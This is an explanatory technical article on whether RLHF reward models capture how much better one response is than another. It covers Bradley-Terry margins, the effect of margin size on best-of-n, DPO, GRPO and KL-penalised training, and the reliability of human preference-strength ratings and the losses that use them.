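# Measuring whether a reward model knows how much better one response is than another

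## What does the size of a reward difference mean, and when does it matter?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which is used in place of a person's judgement of the response. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses and record which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses, because for any prompt it gives some responses often and others almost never. RLHF suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.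 A reader may well prefer one, but there is no correct answer to check them against.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. This tests only the order of the scores, but a person can find one response slightly or vastly better than another. Researchers call this difference of degree preference strength. Its counterpart in the reward model is the margin, the score for one response minus the score for another response to the same prompt. Margins of the wrong size cause problems in some uses of a reward model but make no difference in others.

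### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model, by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one that an annotator chose. The labels contain no scores, so fitting needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B, given prompt x, is the logistic function of the margin:

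P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the reward for A. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of 4 gives 98%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

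A pair with a margin of 0 has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2 in the right direction and rises to 2.13 at a margin of 2 in the wrong direction. A pair's effect on training is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at 0 and 0.02 at 4. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most effect, and near-ties have less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the effect vanishes as the model becomes confident of the right answer. Once a margin reaches 4, training does almost nothing to widen it to 8, even if a person would consider the rejected response terrible.

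Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing would get 50%. A correctly ranked pair counts the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. Ties need a rule, and *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) counts them as errors.

### What the choices leave open

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the scores only through the margin. Adding the same number c to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the margin, because c cancels in (r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c). Scores of 103 and 101 therefore give the same loss and the same ranking as scores of 3 and 1. This means the zero point of the scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. If an answer about tax law scores 7 and a poem written for another prompt scores 5, those scores alone are not evidence that the answer is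 better than the poem.

Multiplying every score by ten doesn't affect ranking accuracy but does change the loss, so the data put some constraint on the scale. The noise in people's choices sets that scale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the Bradley-Terry probability as the logistic function of the true difference in reward divided by a noise scale, s. Doubling both the true rewards and s leaves people's choices unchanged. A fitted margin of 1 therefore means that people choose A over B about 73% of the time, however large the true difference in reward is. Without noise, the data don't determine the scale. If a reward model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss further, so the final scale depends on things like when the developers stop training.

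Agreement about which response is better can be a poor guide to how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone agrees on the better response in each pair, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same large margin. Whitfill and Slocum also note that real datasets mostly contain one comparison per pair, which doesn't show how often people would choose one response over the other. The reward model has to infer that from other pairs.

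By contrast, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted scores converge to the true rewards up to an additive constant. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how people choose, which Whitfill and Slocum dispute. Its error bound also loosens as choices approach certainty, so the paper recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the widest margins, such as the one in a pair that includes dangerous medical advice.

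Some developers have tried to include preference strength directly in reward model training. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a number from the margin inside the loss, using a larger number when annotators had recorded a bigger difference. In Lambert's illustration, a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 would need a margin 3 points wider to reach the same loss as without the subtraction. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard preference strength and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

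### Two reward models that both rank perfectly

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true values of 10, 9 and 0. Reward model A scores them 10, 9 and 0, while reward model B scores them 10, 1 and 0. One policy gives the best response half the time and the worst response the other half, and a second policy always gives the middle response.

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Average for the half-and-half policy | Average for the always-middle policy |
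|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Model B | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Both models order all three pairs correctly, so both have a ranking accuracy of 100%. But on model B's scores, the half-and-half policy averages 5 and the always-middle policy averages 1, while their true averages are 5 and 9. Model B's scores put the two policies in the wrong order, and the same happens with any mix of the best and worst responses that contains the best one between 10% and 90% of the time. Such a mix is truly worth more than the middle response only if it contains the best response more than 90% of the time, but on model B's scores, anything above 10% is enough.

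Decision theory defines the size of a preference by comparing outcomes with gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) includes a procedure that sorts outcomes by preference, then compares each one with a lottery between the worst and the best, adjusting the odds until the two are about equally attractive. On that definition, a middle response is worth 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 if a person would swap it for a gamble between the best and worst responses only when the chance of the best was at least 90%. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make the same argument with an AI system that must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. To make that choice, the system needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which one people prefer.

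One objection is that neither policy in the example is optimal. The optimal policy always gives the response worth 10, and models A and B agree on which response that is. Kaufmann and colleagues accept that when outcomes are certain, the optimal policy depends only on their order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues from this that a reward model needs to be correct only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves order. A mathematical result from Aouad and colleagues supports this view. In their model, noise-free comparisons reveal only order, but well-chosen comparisons still let a policy come within a constant factor of the largest gain possible under a limit on how far it may move from its starting point. However, the model draws true rewards independently from a bell curve, and when the distribution is known, a response's rank in a large sample indicates roughly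 how large its reward is.

The reply fails when the policy cannot give the best response to every prompt. Real policies cannot, because a single set of weights has to serve all prompts and developers deliberately keep the policy close to where it started, so improving the response to one prompt can make the response to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which response people preferred can always pick the most preferred model from those it could feasibly produce. In their example, one model avoids a hazardous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while its rival does slightly better on two other prompts, each worth 0.2, so the rival leads two to one if only wins are counted.

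This theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how often order misleads in practice. Whitfill and Slocum do show that training makes trade-offs of this kind. They tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A higher loss on an example doesn't necessarily mean a worse response, so this figure is better evidence that trade-offs occur than of how much damage they do.

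### Which uses depend on the size of a margin

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list how shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount affects several uses of a reward model. The table below extends their list to the main training methods and adds the effect of doubling every score.

| Use | Depends on | Adding a constant to one prompt's scores | Doubling every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: sample n responses, keep the one that scores highest | Order | No change | No change |
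| Training the policy on pairs that the reward model has ranked | Order | No change | No change |
| Keeping the top-scoring fraction of a dataset with many prompts | Order across prompts | Changes the selection | No change |
| Keeping every response above a fixed score | Absolute level | Changes the selection | Changes the selection |
| Policy gradient: make each sampled response more or less likely according to its score | Spacing | No change on average | Doubles each update |
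| GRPO (policy gradient with scores rescaled within a group), groups of two | Order | No change | No change |
| GRPO, larger groups | Spacing relative to the group's spread | No change | No change |
| Training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy | Margin divided by β | No change | Same as halving β |

Best-of-n depends only on which response scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes this explicit in a proof that uses only the ranking of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves the result unchanged. Models A and B would pick the same response from any sample. The same is true of the simplest form of rejection sampling, where developers fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring response to each prompt.

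Ranked pairs also omit the size of the margin. In a common recipe, developers sample several responses to a prompt, mark the top-scoring one as chosen, and mark either the lowest-scoring one or a random one as rejected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that in both versions the response with the higher reward is always the chosen one. Neither version's labels record how far apart the scores were, so standard DPO treats a margin of 0.1 and a margin of 10 alike. Some variants, such as REBEL, which Lambert describes, use the reward model's margin as part of the training signal.

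Selecting responses across prompts depends on each prompt's zero point, which is arbitrary. In Lambert's example, five prompts have four responses each. Keeping the top response per prompt takes one from every prompt. Keeping the five highest scores overall takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. Adding 0.2 to all four of the fifth prompt's scores would get its best response selected without changing the Bradley-Terry loss.

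Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how shifts like this affect real selections. For six public reward models, they subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. They then kept the 30% of 1,512 responses with the highest shifted scores. For all six models, the human helpfulness ratings of these responses, on a scale from 0 to 4, were 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than those of responses selected on raw scores. So the raw scores did contain useful information about level, even in the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss does not constrain the level. In a separate experiment they trained several versions of a reward model. The version with the highest ranking accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) selected responses rated 0.12 points lower than those selected by the version that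 had learned each prompt's average rating. It is unclear whether selecting lower-rated responses harms the finished policy. A preliminary comparison of policies trained on raw-score and shifted-score selections found no difference.

Policy-gradient methods depend on the spacing between scores. They sample responses from the policy and adjust its weights in proportion to each response's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline such as the average score for the prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy produces the three responses above equally often. Model A's average score is 6.3, so the middle response, which scores 9, has an advantage of +2.7. Model B's average is 3.7 and the middle response scores 1, so its advantage is −2.7. Training with model A would therefore make the middle response more likely and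 training with model B would make it less likely, even though both models rank the responses identically.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and which is especially popular for reasoning tasks, samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that shifting or rescaling all the scores has no effect on GRPO's advantages. In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are. In a group of three or more, the relative spacing of the scores still matters. The middle response, for example, gets +0.59 from model A and −0.59 from model B. In very large groups, the difference in reward is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards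 that the policy's own responses receive.

GRPO discards information about how large reward differences are on one prompt compared with another. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 produce the same advantages as scores of 5.10, 5.09 and 5.00, so a prompt where one response is dangerous gets no more weight than a prompt where the responses differ only in punctuation. The trade-off in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example requires the discarded information. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, so the spread of scores (the reward variance) again affects the size of the updates. However, Lambert notes that on hard problems where only a few sampled answers are correct, the division amplifies a signal that may be worth having. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when developers add several rewards together before dividing, the result does depend on the scale of each reward relative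 to the others. The paper proposes normalising the rewards separately.

Much of RLHF adds a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started as. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and it has an exact solution:

trained probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and it absorbs any constant added to a prompt's scores. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another leaves the margin: training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(margin / β). At β = 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, a margin of 2 by 7.4 and a margin of 4 by 55. An error in the size of a margin therefore has an exponential effect on the policy. (GRPO's penalty has a different gradient, and Vojnovic and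 Yun find that its solution does not take this exponential form.)

A wrong unit is harmless here, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and developers can set β by trial. Model B's error is uneven, so no choice of β turns its scores into the true ones. How much this error lowers the average true value after training depends on the starting policy. With β = 5 and a starting policy that gives all three responses equally often, training on model A yields an average true value of 8.9, and training on model B yields 8.8. If the starting policy instead gives the best response 1% of the time, the middle one 49% and the worst one 50%, the average starts at 4.5. Training on model A then moves most of the probability to the middle response and raises the average to 7.7. Training on model B leaves 43% of the probability on the worst response and raises the average to only 5.2.

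## What do human ratings of preference strength measure?

Model B's scores were wrong compared with true values that the example assumed. Real responses don't come with true values, so researchers check the size of a reward model's margins by asking people how much better one response is than another and treating their answers as the truth. Whether this is justified depends on what people have in mind when they answer and how consistently they answer.

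### How researchers collect preference strength

The simplest method adds a grade to the usual comparison. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators picked the better response and then chose one of four levels for how much better it was. For Llama 3, the levels ran from "significantly better" to "marginally better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta treated the top two levels alike in training and discarded the pairs in the bottom two.

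*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call a tie. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. The final scale has seven levels, including 0, although no annotator entered a 0. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to −0.33, which rounds to 0, so a 0 means that annotators mildly disagreed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale for 40,476 pairs, including programming tasks and prompts in 13 languages other than English.

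Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" have an order but no fixed spacing, so there is no basis for treating one as worth three times as much as the other. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other, reasoning that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Their CardinalPrefs dataset contains more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators, who reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. In one pair valued highly, at 6.34, the better response lists common data structures and the other is just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair valued at 0.13, both responses correctly explain the term "nuclear family", but one is more formal and informative.

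Binary questions about pairs of preferences can also provide information about preference strength. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, a 2025 paper, asks in which of two comparisons the chosen response is more clearly better. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, answers to such questions determine the scores up to a choice of zero and unit. However, the 2025 paper collected its answers from GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show how well people can make these judgements.

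Other researchers infer strength from data they already have. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and more of them agree when one response is clearly better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested both signals on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who also marked every preference as slight or clear. They trained reward models to give wider margins to pairs with a stronger signal, then measured ranking accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Using agreement raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Using the annotators' own strength labels raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time didn't help, possibly because the recorded times included extra work such as writing justifications.

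When four people agree on a pair, its label is less likely to be a mistake, and better labels would improve ranking accuracy by themselves. The gain from agreement is therefore not evidence that agreement measures how much people care.

### Intensity and consensus

Intensity is how much a person cares about the difference between two responses. Consensus is how many people favour the same one. The Bradley-Terry margin depends only on consensus. If a share p of people prefer a response, the margin that fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)). If 98% of people slightly prefer a response, its margin is ln 49, or about 3.9. If 60% prefer it and care a great deal, the margin is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The margin is almost ten times as large for the pair that people care about less. A margin learned from binary choices therefore doesn't necessarily measure intensity, even when the reward model predicts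 those choices perfectly.

The two quantities are often correlated. When two responses are nearly equal in value, small errors of judgement can change which one people choose, but such errors are too small to change the choice when the difference in value is large. The correlation fails when a difference is trivial but easy to see, as with the spelling error in Whitfill and Slocum's example, or when people have different tastes.

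A 60% share is itself ambiguous. Everyone might waver, choosing response A on 60% of occasions, or 60% of people might always choose A while the rest always choose B. Both cases produce a margin of 0.4. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that asking the same person twice separates them:

P(two people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ / 2

Here τ measures how much people differ in their lasting preferences. When two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time, τ is 0 if people waver and contradict themselves just as often, and 0.96 if their tastes are settled and they never contradict themselves. Even this test doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

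Some rating instructions mix how much better a response is with how many people would prefer it. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. That percentage can be used directly in the loss, where it is equivalent to a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1. But annotators are then predicting other people's choices instead of judging how much better the response is. An annotator who followed the instruction would give the top grade to a trivial correction that everyone would prefer. Such labels are useful for testing calibration, which compares margins with how often people choose each response, but they don't help a developer decide whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another.

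### The argument that binary comparisons are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only binary comparisons can always find the most preferred model. Their theorem is about trade-offs of this kind. It concerns one party's preferences over whole language models, and they take that party to be the developer. The preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory: the developer can compare any two models, the comparisons contain no cycles or sudden jumps, and mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. Given these axioms, a model's value is the average score of its responses to each prompt, summed over all prompts.

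The proof uses two models and two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1, and the second is better on prompt 2. A developer who cares more about prompt 1 prefers the first model, and a developer who cares more about prompt 2 prefers the second. But both developers would give the same answer whenever they compare two responses to the same prompt. Their datasets are therefore identical however many of these comparisons they collect, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, and it is the wrong model for one of them.

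The theorem assumes that each comparison reveals the developer's preference without noise. The Bradley-Terry model relies on noise, so the theorem counts against it only if choice frequencies don't measure importance. Besides the spelling example, Whitfill and Slocum offer two pieces of evidence that they don't. First, the amounts in CardinalPrefs cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would. This is weak evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model makes the noise in choices logistic but doesn't restrict how true differences vary from pair to pair. Second, a model trained on payments predicted unseen payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on binary choices. The payments evidently contain learnable information, but the gap overstates the advantage of training on them, since only the first model was trained to minimise this error.

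In a more direct test, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed on just three prompts, and the annotators had already given a choice and a payment for each. The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a version that fits payment size. The payment version favoured the model that the annotator preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which the payment version was right in 44 and ordinary DPO in 16, with ties counting as right for both. Binary choices were therefore usually enough, and payments helped when the model with more wins was not the one that annotators preferred overall.

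The benefit was less clear in full-scale training. In a simulation where a reward model supplied the true values, training on exact margins produced a 50% higher average reward than training on binary labels, which shows what strength labels could contribute without human error. With the real payments, the two versions gave the preferred response about equally often on unseen pairs (51.6% against 51.1%). Weighting each pair by its payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The payment version did better on pairs that differed in substance and worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). The theory predicts that it would get about as many pairs right, but more of the important ones. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with those of GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

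### Reward models on contested pairs

If margins don't measure intensity, they might still measure consensus. In that case, they should be narrower where people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in which annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. They called a pair contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

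For each dataset, they trained some Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority's choice and others on every annotator's choice. They also trained regression models to predict the HelpSteer2 ratings directly. The table gives the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model assigned to the response it favoured, where 0.5 would be a tie. The last two columns give the regression models' average difference in score.

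| Type of pair (number in MultiPref, HelpSteer2) | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels | Regression, averaged ratings | Regression, all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference (127, 298) | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Agreed tie (141, 117) | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Contested (178, 147) | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.573 |
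| Contested, strong preferences on both sides (74, 69) | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.692 |

On MultiPref, the models' margins were about as wide on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly narrower on contested pairs. Training on every label narrowed the margins everywhere but did not change this pattern. In every column, contested pairs with strong preferences on both sides had wider margins than contested pairs in general, though there were few such pairs.

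The margins were narrower for ties, so they carry some information about strength. This may be because they partly reflect how different two responses look. In one contested MultiPref pair, two answers to a question about whether to give a gold or silver necklace were 356 and 53 words long. The answers look very different, but people disagreed about which was better. Zhang and colleagues found that length played a part in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs they examined and in 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%.

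Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a narrow margin could identify the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. Margins, including those from two leading public reward models, scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A reward model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of ranking accuracy. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text, but a single score doesn't capture it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has since taken up the idea of predicting a spread, using four datasets with several labels per pair.

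### How consistently people rate strength

Published agreement figures can make strength ratings look more reliable than they are. The usual measure is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw ratings had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest ratings for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Then dropping pairs with an overall rating of 0 raised it to 0.878. Only the first figure describes how well annotators agree, because each later step removes disagreement by design. *Diverging Preferences* reports even lower figures for unfiltered data, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

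People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They favoured the same response in 74% of the 46 pairs they had first rated "much better" and 59% of the 29 they had first rated "slightly better". This suggests that the strength ratings carry real information, but with so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

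*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated the harmfulness of two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In another dataset, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case from a set that the researchers selected for inconsistency.

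Averaging over many people removes such errors only if the errors in each direction balance out. They didn't in the harm ratings, where the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. However, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with judgements about values and other open-ended questions.

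### Ratings as ground truth

Even a perfectly consistent rater may use a scale differently from everyone else. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. A two-point gap therefore means different things depending on who reported it. Ordinal MAE, which measures a reward model's average error in rating levels, treats all two-point gaps as equal.

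Groups of annotators can also differ in how strong their ratings are. Most of HelpSteer3-Preference came from annotators at the company Scale AI, whose ratings peaked near −2 and 2. The multilingual part came from annotators at another company, Translated, whose ratings peaked near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also supplied the ratings for HelpSteer2-Preference, which peak near 0, and the programming prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones but drew strong ratings.

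Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences in scale by dividing each annotator's payments by that annotator's standard deviation. This changes only the unit for any one person, but it gives every annotator the same spread, so someone who truly cares more about the quality of responses no longer counts for more. Without this step, a richer person might count for more because they offer more for the same improvement. The theorem concerns one developer's preferences, so the issue doesn't arise there, but the dataset combines five people's preferences.

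The choice of raters matters for individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on MultiPref and found that the two groups' majorities favoured opposite responses in 9.2% of cases. These reversals cancelled out in the ranking of six language models, which was the same for both groups. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it doesn't fully benefit from that cancellation.

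People's stated preferences also depend on whether they rate responses separately or compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, compare them in pairs. The ratings and comparisons were inconsistent in 58% of 500 cases. That figure overstates the conflict, because equal ratings count as inconsistent with a preference for either response, and people gave many responses the top score. The method also affected how much trained systems appeared to improve. When people compared responses directly, a system built on comparison data gained 11.2 points over the starting model and one built on ratings gained 5.3. When people rated responses separately, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

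HelpSteer2-Preference shows much closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.90 between strength ratings and differences in separate helpfulness scores. However, its annotators scored both responses just before comparing them, and the researchers filtered out the outliers. Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A direct comparison can pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

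People also can't rate differences they don't notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall quality scores with separate ratings of ten kinds of error and found that the overall scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Someone who doesn't notice dangerous medical advice won't pay to have it corrected, so even a carefully elicited payment can miss the kind of error Whitfill and Slocum most want it to capture.

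The best argument for using strength ratings is that they improve results despite these faults, as the payments did when annotators chose between whole models. It is less clear how to use them. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2-Preference with three different losses and measured their ranking accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Ignoring strength gave 91.5%, as did subtracting the strength rating from the margin inside the loss, which is how Meta used the ratings for Llama 2. Multiplying each pair's loss by its strength rating, which makes strong preferences count for more in training without requiring any particular margin, gave 92.7%. In this test, the ratings were more useful for weighting pairs than for setting how far apart the two responses' scores should be.

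## How close do a reward model's margins come to human strength ratings?

Strength ratings can also test a finished reward model. A developer takes pairs that people have rated, computes the margin for each and checks whether wide margins go with strong ratings. Margins and ratings are hard to compare because a rating is one of a few grades, while a margin is a number without a fixed unit. Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness ratings directly, and its scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, like the ratings. Their best Bradley-Terry model scored the responses in RewardBench from −33.5 to 2.7. A margin of 2 is therefore half the regression model's range but about a twentieth of the Bradley-Terry model's.

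A reward model's margins and human strength ratings are in different units, so researchers either fit cut-off points that convert margins into grades or use a correlation, which doesn't depend on the unit.

### Turning a margin into a rating level

Statisticians often analyse star ratings and survey answers with the ordered logit model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models. Suppose ratings run from −3 to 3, with positive numbers meaning that the first response is better. Six thresholds divide the margins into seven intervals, one for each rating. If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on each side of zero, a margin of 1.8 falls between 1.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to a rating of 2 ("better").

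People who see the same pair can give different ratings, so the model assigns a probability to each level:

P(rating is k or lower) = σ(t_k − margin)

P(rating is exactly k) = σ(t_k − margin) − σ(t_(k−1) − margin)

Here t_k is the threshold at the top of level k, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The bottom level has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0, and the top level has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1. At a margin of 1.8, the probabilities are 33% for level 3, 24% for level 2, 21% for level 1 and 21% for the other four levels combined. With two levels and the threshold at zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

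Once each margin has a predicted level, the simplest score is the ordinal MAE (mean absolute error), which is how many levels apart the predicted and human ratings are on average. Exact accuracy is the share of pairs where the two match, and accuracy within one level is the share where they differ by at most one. The table is a worked example with four pairs, using the thresholds above.

| Margin | Predicted level | Human rating | Error in levels |
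|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.7 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The errors add up to 3, so the ordinal MAE is 0.75. Exact accuracy is 50%, and accuracy within one level is 75%. Ranking accuracy is also 75%, because only the third margin has the wrong sign.

These figures depend on how the evaluator picks a level. The table uses the level whose interval contains the margin. Picking the most probable level instead would assign the margin of 1.8 to level 3, raising the MAE to 1.00 and cutting exact accuracy to 25%. The two rules are approximately equivalent only when the thresholds are far apart, though Afsharrad and colleagues describe them as equivalent. If the ordered logit model is right, the interval rule gives the lowest expected MAE and the most-probable rule gives the highest expected exact accuracy.

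Ordinal MAE mixes mistakes about direction with mistakes about strength. Rating a slightly better response as slightly worse is a two-level error, and so is rating it as much better, but only the first would train the policy in the wrong direction. A low MAE also doesn't show that a margin of 4 means twice as much as a margin of 2, because cubing every margin and threshold would leave the predicted levels unchanged. Unlike ranking accuracy, ordinal MAE does test whether pairs with stronger ratings tend to have wider margins.

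### How different losses treat a strong preference

Whether margins match ratings depends partly on the training loss. The scaled loss multiplies each pair's loss by its strength rating, while Meta's margin loss subtracts a number based on the strength rating from the margin. Both losses keep falling as the margin widens, so neither sets an upper limit on the margin, even for a slight preference.

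The soft-label loss treats a grade as the share p of people who would prefer the response:

loss = −p log σ(margin) − (1 − p) log σ(−margin)

The loss is lowest when the margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the better response. One published scheme with four grades uses shares of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which correspond to margins of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Liu and colleagues justify the method by assuming that annotators' numbers average out to the true share, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. Even if that assumption holds, the margin reflects how many people prefer the response, not how strongly they prefer it.

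Afsharrad and colleagues' ordinal loss is −log P(observed rating) under the ordered logit formula. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. For a middle level such as "slightly better", the loss is lowest when the margin is halfway between that level's two thresholds. For the top level, the loss is the same as the margin loss, except that the number subtracted is learned in training.

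The table below shows how strongly each loss would change a margin that has already reached 4. Positive numbers widen the margin and negative numbers narrow it. The scaled and margin losses use 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", the soft-label loss uses 95% and 75%, and the ordinal loss uses the thresholds from the worked example.

| Loss | Pair rated "much better" | Pair rated "slightly better" |
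|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Scaled | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Margin | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Soft-label | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Ordinal | +0.18 | −0.89 |

Only the soft-label and ordinal losses correct a margin that is too wide for a slight preference.

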